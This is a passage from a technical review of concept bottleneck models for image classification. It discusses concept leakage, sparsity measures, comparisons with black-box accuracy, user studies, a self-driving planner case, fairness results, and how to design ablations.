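The largest gain was on aPY, where the soft joint model came within 0.6 points of the black box. Its concept accuracy only rose from 96.7% to 96.8%, so better concept predictions are unlikely to explain the gain. The penalty may have reduced overfitting. But leakage would also raise task accuracy without raising concept accuracy, and even with this penalty the model still benefits overall from leaking information about the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can have clean concepts without losing accuracy.

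### Why gaps from different papers don't compare

The black box in that table identifies 91.9% of the birds in CUB. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network that identifies only 76.7%. Koh and colleagues' standard model reached 82.5%. These figures depend on the networks, their earlier training and how researchers prepare the images.

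Much of this difference usually carries over to the CBM. The most accurate penalised model in Galliamov and colleagues' experiments reached 77.8% on CUB, 14 points below its black box. De Santis and colleagues' model reached 73.7% with about five concepts per decision, only 3 points below its black box. The first model is more accurate even though it falls further below its black box.

The accuracy gap also can't be compared reliably across papers. A joint CBM trailed the black box by 2.4 points in Koh and colleagues' experiment and by 21.1 in Galliamov and colleagues', although both used the same birds and kind of labels. Training choices must account for much of that difference. A useful comparison keeps the starting network and training data fixed and changes only the concept layer or the class predictor.

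### Sparse class predictors

Even a linear class predictor can be unreadable if every class depends on thousands of concepts. Label-free models and their successors therefore add a penalty on the predictor's weights W, called the elastic net:

λ[(1 − α) · ½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁]

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty rather than the concept weight. The second term shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones, so many weights become exactly zero. A common choice is α = 0.99. The builder starts with a λ that removes nearly all weights and lowers it until the predictor uses the desired number of concepts.

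Srivastava and colleagues set that limit using the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a short explanation can leave out when the limit is too loose. Its model correctly labelled a photograph "frying", and the strongest concepts were sensible ones such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed to the score. The weakest 307 together mattered about as much as the top eight, and removing them changed the answer to "cooking".

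Sparsity has a price, which is small if the concepts are informative. Srivastava and colleagues trained predictors with an NEC of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. As a control, they replaced the concept layer with random directions that had no meaning at all:

| Dataset | Concept layer | Accuracy at NEC 5 | Average over the six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 67.6% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | label-free | 84.1% | 85.4% |
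| CIFAR-10 | VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| CUB | random | 68.9% | 73.4% |
| CUB | label-free | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | random | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet | label-free | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet | VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an NEC limit of five clearly separates real concepts from random directions. On CUB, random directions beat the label-free concepts by 15 points even at that limit, probably because the starting network had learned to recognise the 200 species, so a few arbitrary mixtures of its activations carry a lot of information about them. A low NEC therefore limits leakage but doesn't rule it out.

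### Random words as concepts

Using a list of random words as concepts gives results similar to using random directions, which have no names. De Santis and colleagues describe earlier findings that a long enough list can match the accuracy of concepts chosen by people or language models. When the class predictor is dense, about half as many words as the network has activations can be enough.

De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM needs only one or two random words per prediction to come close to black-box accuracy on CUB. This happens because the detector looks for each concept only in photographs of the species it was listed for. If the random word "sofa" is listed only for crows, its unit learns to detect crows. Sparsity can't prevent this, since a single such unit is enough to identify the species.

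Making the detector search every image for every concept sharply reduced accuracy for both random words and real concepts. At low concept counts, real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random words. With about five concepts per decision, the corrected VLG-CBM was 69.1% accurate, and its concept predictions had an average AUROC of 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The original model's 75.8% accuracy at NEC 5 is therefore poor evidence that five meaningful concepts are enough to recognise a bird.

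De Santis and colleagues also object to NEC itself. With only three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Yet one class can look very different from image to image, as with a peeled pineapple and pineapples in a field, and may need many concepts even if each image needs few. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts per decision. A concept's contribution u is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each input and class, NCC is the smallest m for which

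u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₘ₎ ≥ τ · Σ u

where u₍₁₎ is the largest contribution and τ is usually 0.95. The final figure is the average over inputs and classes. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top three make up 96% of the total, so NCC is 3, although five weights are non-zero. The drawback is that the remaining 5% can still decide a close call between two classes.

### The current gap on ImageNet

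De Santis and colleagues try to narrow the gap by taking the concepts from the black box itself. Their mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) method trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, then gives a language model, GPT-4.1, images that do and don't activate each unit. GPT-4.1 names the unit's concept and labels up to 1,000 images for it. These labels are used to train a new concept layer, which feeds into a sparse predictor. For ImageNet, this produced 2,648 concepts, and naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept.

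All the models in this comparison start from the same network on each dataset. "Average" covers six NCC levels from 5 to 30:

| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | Skin lesions, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
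| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

The gap on ImageNet is 4 points with about five concepts per decision and 2.5 points on average. The corrected VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because searching every image for every concept would take about 300 days on one GPU.

*AnyBottle* reports accuracy equal to or higher than its black-box teacher's on six image datasets. On five of them, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same autoencoder dictionary. But its concepts are units that the autoencoder discovered. De Santis and colleagues chose not to use such units directly because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what it detects. Matching the black box's accuracy is also easier if the units can encode any information the black box used.

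The M-CBM also leaks. On CUB, it is more accurate with its real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either at an NCC of 10 or more. Fully clean concepts would therefore probably lower accuracy on ImageNet by more than 4 points.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to recover accuracy through distillation, in which the class predictor also learns from the predictions of a black-box teacher. Unlike a residual channel, distillation adds no unlabelled activations. It can help the predictor use its concepts better, but it can't supply a missing concept.

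### What people gain from the concepts

A person's accuracy when working with the model may matter more than the model's accuracy alone. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 participants in two studies. Each participant classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one study, or ten birds as one of two sparrow species in the other. The model was right on eight of the ten. Participants saw either no model output, the predicted label alone, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could change.

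| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant differences between them. Concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For sparrows, only the groups with concepts did significantly better than unaided participants, but their advantage over the label-only group was not significant.

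About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so. Without them, the editing group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's (p = 0.049). More motivated participants may have been more likely to edit, although the same exclusion made no difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see, and people use the controls. Participants who edited concepts also rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its errors.

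The study favours concepts in one respect, because every supported group received labels from the same CBM and the comparison therefore leaves out any accuracy lost by using one. A stricter test would give the label-only group labels from a more accurate black box. The sparrow results allow a rough estimate of how much that would matter. People with editable concepts were right 89% of the time when the model was right and 60% when it was wrong, so each extra point of model error would lower their accuracy by about 0.3 points. A 4-point loss in model accuracy, like the one on ImageNet, would lower it by 1.2 points, which is less than their 4-point lead over the label-only group, if that lead is real.

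### Concepts in a self-driving car

*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) describes a test in which concepts revealed a dangerous misunderstanding. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a module inside a car's neural planner. It predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner uses them to choose the car's path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

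On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver wrongly assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes another case, in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. It still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

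MIT News reports that in larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations also made people significantly better at predicting the car's behaviour. Tomov, who works at Motional and helped to lead the research, says driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners. The team used an earlier experimental planner with known gaps, so it had more faults for the concepts to reveal than a finished system might have.

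Both accounts call the explanations causally faithful because the concepts determine the car's path. This rules out explanations invented afterwards, but it doesn't rule out leakage, where a value named "close to cyclist" also carries other information about the scene. Training the module to imitate a black box rewards such leakage. Neither account describes a test for it, so the loss of under 1% may not hold for a module with clean concepts.

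### Small gains in fairness

A bottleneck might also make a model fairer by hiding details such as faces. Tong and colleagues tested this on models that recognise 200 activities in photographs of people from the ImSitu dataset. To measure bias amplification, they added random errors to the true activity labels until the labels matched the model's performance, then compared how well the model's predictions and these labels revealed a person's gender. Bias amplification is how much better the predictions reveal it.

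| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Black box, debiased | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| Sparse CBM | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Top-k CBM | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| Top-k CBM, debiased | 42.7% | 6.3% |

The sparse CBM lost 2.6 points of accuracy and reduced bias amplification by only 0.5 points. The top-k CBM, which keeps the k highest concept values for each image and sets the rest to zero, had higher accuracy and less bias amplification. With about 30 concepts per image, it was 37.5% accurate, while a sparse predictor with about 31 was only 12% accurate.

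Debiasing means training the model against an adversary trained to predict gender from the model's output. Tong and colleagues highlight a 28% reduction in bias amplification for the debiased top-k model compared with the ordinary black box. Debiasing the black box without adding a concept layer achieves more than half of that reduction. The concept layer accounts for the remaining 0.9 points, with almost the same accuracy.

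Removing biased concepts was less effective. Some of the concepts that best predicted gender were obvious, such as "a necktie", but others seemed innocuous, such as "clay" and "a mat". When Tong and colleagues deleted the biased concepts and retrained the class predictor, bias did not fall, apparently because the new predictor picked up gender from the remaining concepts. Setting the biased concepts to zero in the finished model, without retraining, reduced bias amplification by 0.3 to 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6 points.

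## Finding out which components matter

A model with clean concepts usually combines several components, such as a penalty on leakage, hard concepts and a flexible class predictor. To measure what one component contributes, researchers run an ablation. They remove the component or replace it with a simpler one, keep everything else the same, retrain the model and compare the scores.

### A design with eight models

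Each of these three components has two settings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models. Training each with five random seeds takes 40 runs. All eight can use joint training. The penalty acts on the scores before the threshold, so it also works with hard concepts.

The XOR task, where y = 1 if exactly one of two labelled concepts is present, shows why all eight are worth training. These results are idealised because they assume that the encoder hides extra information only if doing so helps the class predictor and neither the penalty nor the threshold prevents it.

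| Penalty | Concepts | Class predictor | Task accuracy | Leakage per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | soft | linear | 100% | 1 bit |
| off | soft | flexible | 100% | 0 |
| off | hard | linear | 75% | 0 |
| off | hard | flexible | 100% | 0 |
| on | soft | linear | 75% | 0 |
| on | soft | flexible | 100% | 0 |
| on | hard | linear | 75% | 0 |
| on | hard | flexible | 100% | 0 |

In the first row, the encoder compensates for the linear predictor's limits. Each concept score reveals the answer, even though the true concept alone carries no information about it.

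Many ablations start from the full model, here the last row, and remove one component at a time. Removing the penalty changes nothing, and neither does switching to soft concepts. Using a linear predictor lowers accuracy by 25 points but leaves leakage at zero. Each of the three components prevents leakage on its own, so leakage appears only when all three are missing. Someone who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them affects leakage.

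Adding one component at a time to the model in the first row is also misleading because the penalty and hard concepts each appear to lower accuracy by 25 points, but they don't lower it when the predictor is flexible.

In statistics, two components interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The size of the interaction is the first component's effect when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. With soft concepts, the penalty doesn't change accuracy if the predictor is flexible but lowers it by 25 points if the predictor is linear, so the interaction is 0 − (−25) = 25 points.

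The full design also uses its runs efficiently. To estimate the average effect of the penalty, the builder compares 20 runs with 20 others. Removing one component at a time takes only 20 runs, but each comparison is between five runs and five others. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the standard error is 0.32s in the full design and 0.63s when removing one component at a time. Interactions between two components have a standard error of 0.63s even in the full design, so 40 runs are enough to detect only fairly large ones.

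### Keeping the comparison fair

Every model being compared needs the same data, starting network, training length and tuning effort. Replacing single numbers with vectors also changes the model's capacity, so capacity should be tested separately. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proposes testing this in an aircraft-control task by giving each concept 1, 8 or 16 numbers. Its other ablations switch off subsets of four losses, add label noise, remove or merge concepts, and include a placebo concept as a baseline for judging the effects of real ones.

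*TRACE* (2026), which presents a model for assessing how brain tumours respond to treatment, tests its components with a weaker design. It disables one component at a time and evaluates every variant on a single split of the data, the one with the strongest results. If the full model's score on that split was partly luck, the comparison will make every variant look worse than it is.

Several seeds are necessary even when accuracy is stable. Feng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* that models with nearly identical accuracy can rely on very different internal logic. With one run per setting, the builder can't tell whether a difference comes from the component or from the particular solution that training happened to find. Using the same five seeds for all eight models lets the builder compare them seed by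 seed.

Each run should get four kinds of score:

- **Task accuracy**, alongside the ceiling set by the true concepts.
- **Concept accuracy**.
- **Leakage**, with at least one measure that no component minimises during training, such as URR for a few withheld concepts.
- **Interventions**, meaning task accuracy after a few corrections and after all of them.

Random interventions make corrections to concept embedding models more effective, but Parisini and colleagues found that they can also increase leakage, by putting more information about other concepts into the vectors. One score isn't enough to judge this component, because a builder's decision to keep or drop it could depend on which of these two effects they measured.

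### Ablations of information penalties

Galliamov and colleagues compared versions of their penalty on information about the input, using a soft joint CBM on CUB and three runs per version:

| Version | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bound-based, unmodified | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| Bound-based, gradients clipped at 1.0 | 94.8% | 66.3% |
| Bound-based, gradients clipped at 0.1 | 94.8% | 65.0% |
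| Bound-based, entropy gradient stopped | 95.8% | 72.6% |
| Estimator-based | 95.8% | 72.7% |

The same model without a penalty reached 70.8%, 10 points higher than with the unmodified bound-based version. Galliamov and colleagues suspect that the gradient from the entropy term damaged the image network. Stopping this gradient raised the result by 12 points, which is strong evidence that it matters. The evidence for the penalty itself is weaker, since the model with the gradient stopped beat the plain model by only 2 points.

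Changing the penalty's strength had almost no effect on task accuracy. For six values of β between 0.1 and 0.9, accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% on CUB and varied by no more than 0.8 points on AwA2 and aPY. If compression caused the gain, a ninefold change in strength should probably have made more difference, unless the effect had already levelled off at 0.1. The result is also consistent with most of the gain coming from the added noise, which is present at every strength.

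Training length mattered far more than the penalty, with the plain CBM rising from 70.8% after 100 epochs to 79.5% after 1,000. The penalty added almost 2 points after 100 epochs and 1.1 to 1.5 after 1,000. If one model trained longer than the other, the difference could therefore easily hide the penalty's effect or be mistaken for it. The choice of image network was less of a problem, since the penalty also added about 2 points with a ResNet-18.

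Their main experiment contains a full eight-model design, with hard or soft concepts, joint or independent training, and the penalty on or off. The bound-based penalty changed task accuracy by these amounts:

| Model | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hard, independent | +4.5 | −1.3 |
| Soft, joint | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Soft, independent | +0.4 | −0.5 |

On CUB, the penalty's benefit depends heavily on the other two components. But the model that gained most from it on CUB lost most on AwA2, so this interaction may be specific to CUB. Galliamov and colleagues also tuned the penalty only on the soft joint model, which may put the other three models at a disadvantage.

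The penalty's benefit also depended on the quality of the concepts. One test replaced some CUB concepts with random ones and averaged accuracy over a series of interventions. The bound-based model was 11 points ahead of the plain one with the original concepts, 7 points ahead with 32 random concepts, and slightly behind with 64.

### Separating the leakage loss from the flexible predictor

Moreau and colleagues changed two components of their model, adding the leakage loss and replacing the linear class predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer. Their ablation on N24News, with the smaller CLIP, gives these results:

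| Change | Task accuracy | Concept error | Task leakage (CTL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor to Kolmogorov–Arnold layer | 98.11% to 98.04% | 0.220 to 0.107 | 0.208 to 0.145 |
| No leakage loss to leakage loss | 98.18% to 97.97% | 0.170 to 0.158 | 0.279 to 0.075 |

The new predictor therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in concept error. The leakage loss accounts for most of the reduction in leakage, although measuring leakage with CTL gives this loss an advantage because it was designed to minimise CTL.

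The figures look like averages over both settings of the other component, because the two figures for CTL have the same midpoint in each row, about 0.177, and the other columns show the same pattern. Averages can hide an interaction. In the main comparison on the same data, the full model had a CTL of 0.005 and a concept error of 0.079. If it scored the same in the ablation, the results for the other three models follow by subtraction:

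| | CTL, linear | CTL, Kolmogorov–Arnold | Concept error, linear | Concept error, Kolmogorov–Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without leakage loss | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| With leakage loss | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

On this reconstruction, the flexible predictor doesn't reduce leakage by itself, but it makes the leakage loss much more effective. The leakage loss makes concept predictions worse with a linear predictor and better with a flexible one. This is plausible because leaking helps the encoder with the task when the predictor is linear, so the leakage loss works against the task. However, the main comparison and the ablation may come from different runs, so confirming the reconstruction would require separate results for each predictor with and without the leakage loss.

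Moreau and colleagues also added both components to two other kinds of CBM. Leakage fell by between 46% and 97%, which suggests that the combination works outside their model. But this result doesn't show how much each component contributed.

### Interactions between losses

Verghese and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on synthetic data, training 10,500 small models. They varied the strength of the full-intervention and monotonic losses, the number and importance of missing concepts, and the relations between concepts. Their regression confirmed that the two losses reduce different kinds of harm. But it estimated only an average effect for each component, not how the components interact, although the experiment's design would allow both.

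Letting the gradient of the monotonic loss reach the concept encoder significantly increased concept error, which supports the decision to block it. Sampling more than five correction steps per batch for this loss brought little further benefit. The CUB experiment is less complete because it doesn't include a model with the monotonic loss alone.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* contains a real example of overlapping components. Its model has several losses that tie each concept to the right region of the image. Removing all of them lowered a spatial alignment score by 35 to 81 points across six datasets, with little change in task accuracy or concept prediction. Removing any single loss left the score far higher than removing them all, so testing only single removals would underestimate their combined effect. Each setting had only one run, but effects this large are unlikely to be chance.

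*SL-CBM* (2026) tests two other losses meant to improve how well the model locates concepts in an image. It tries eight weights for an entropy loss, each with and without a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss made class accuracy and localisation less stable and left concept accuracy about the same. Very high entropy weights produced maps so sparse that the model learned poorly.

There is less evidence on orthogonality losses. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested theirs on four kinds of CBM, which is better than testing it on one, but they measured leakage only indirectly. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, adding a different orthogonality loss raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.32 to 0.33. That experiment studied directions in an ordinary trained network, so it provides little evidence about class predictions in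 a CBM.

### Concept filters and visual grounding

Task accuracy is a poor test of the filters in a label-free CBM, because the shuffled-label experiment showed that even meaningless concepts can give an accurate model. An ablation of a filter should therefore measure whether the remaining concepts match their names. It also needs a control that removes the same number of concepts at random, because shortening the list can itself change the results. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* includes such a control, averaged over ten random trials. Removing concepts by an entropy-based score worked better than random removal and tended to remove irrelevant concepts first.

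The same paper measures the effects of distillation and a non-linearity separately. The non-linearity, which the paper describes as necessary for a trustworthy CBM, lowered accuracy and had the larger effect of the two. Distillation then recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy.

The most informative ablation of VLG-CBM is by De Santis and colleagues, who made the detector search every photograph for every concept. VLG-CBM lost about 7 points on CUB, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit of visual grounding came from using the class labels. It still kept much of its advantage over the label-free CBM.

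### Benchmarks for comparing components

On real data, researchers seldom know whether the model or the labels caused a failure. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using generated data. In one task, the model sorts pictures of invented robots into two types, which are defined by a known rule about their body parts. Researchers can change the concept list, the label noise or the image resolution while keeping everything else fixed. The experiments use ten random seeds and paired significance tests.

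When a standard CBM used the concepts from the true rule, correcting all of them raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for a black box. The next experiment replaced one of these concepts, foot shape, with the six kinds of foot seen in training. The test robots had ten kinds, and accuracy after all corrections was only 85.7%. Three more expressive designs also failed to beat the black box. Only the concept list had changed, so that change must have caused the loss.

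The benchmark also includes a control for interventions, in which the tester inserts the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, instead of the true concepts. This corrects nothing, so any fall in accuracy comes from discarding the exact values. For concepts that CLIP or a language model had chosen or labelled, rounding lowered accuracy about as much as inserting the true values did, because the models had relied on leakage. With the human-style concept lists, true values helped more than rounded predictions in every design.

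Removing the concept losses from an energy-based model made it 8 points more accurate on the incomplete list. Another experiment fixed the class predictor's weight for "has knees" at zero, as a user might do if knees seemed irrelevant. This improved accuracy before corrections, because the encoder could only guess that concept. But correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points with the constraint, compared with about 8 without it. The constraint would therefore have looked beneficial in an ablation that measured only accuracy before corrections.

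*CBM-Bench* instead compares five complete designs on CUB and two datasets with labelled object parts. It measures leakage, how completely a few concepts support the answer, and the share of a concept's visual evidence that falls in the correct region. It also measures purity, the gap between the best and second-best predicted matches for each true concept. Purity can be misleading when concepts are related. If black wings and black tails always occurred together, even a perfect encoder would score zero for both. Soft concepts leaked more than hard ones, but models with hard concepts were often less accurate and more difficult to train. The designs differ in several ways, so the benchmark is better for choosing a model than for identifying which part of it works.

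### Which components have repeated support

| Component | Evidence for its effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hard instead of soft concepts | less leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues and *CBM-Bench* | repeated |
| Probabilities instead of logits | less leakage in Parisini and colleagues; consistent results in Koh and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues | repeated |
| Flexible class predictor | less leakage on non-linear tasks in Parisini and colleagues; better concepts in Moreau and colleagues | two papers, different effects |
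| Random interventions in embedding models | better corrections in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues | repeated for corrections, one paper for added leakage |
| Minimal CBM penalty | lower URR in Almudévar and colleagues | one paper |
| Concepts' information bottleneck | lower OIS in Galliamov and colleagues | one paper, several models |
| Leakage loss | lower CTL in Moreau and colleagues | one paper |
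| Monotonic loss | less harm from partial corrections in Verghese and colleagues | one paper |
| Region losses | better spatial alignment in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* | one paper, one run per setting |

*Measuring What Matters* counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, and 72 of them use CUB. When results from these papers agree, the agreement may partly reflect CUB's labels, especially where all images of a species share one list of attributes.

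The three information penalties are hard to rank because they were tested with different leakage scores. A fair comparison would involve training a model with each penalty, plus a control with added noise but no penalty, on the same synthetic data, whose hidden properties the researcher knows, and then scoring each model with URR and interventions.
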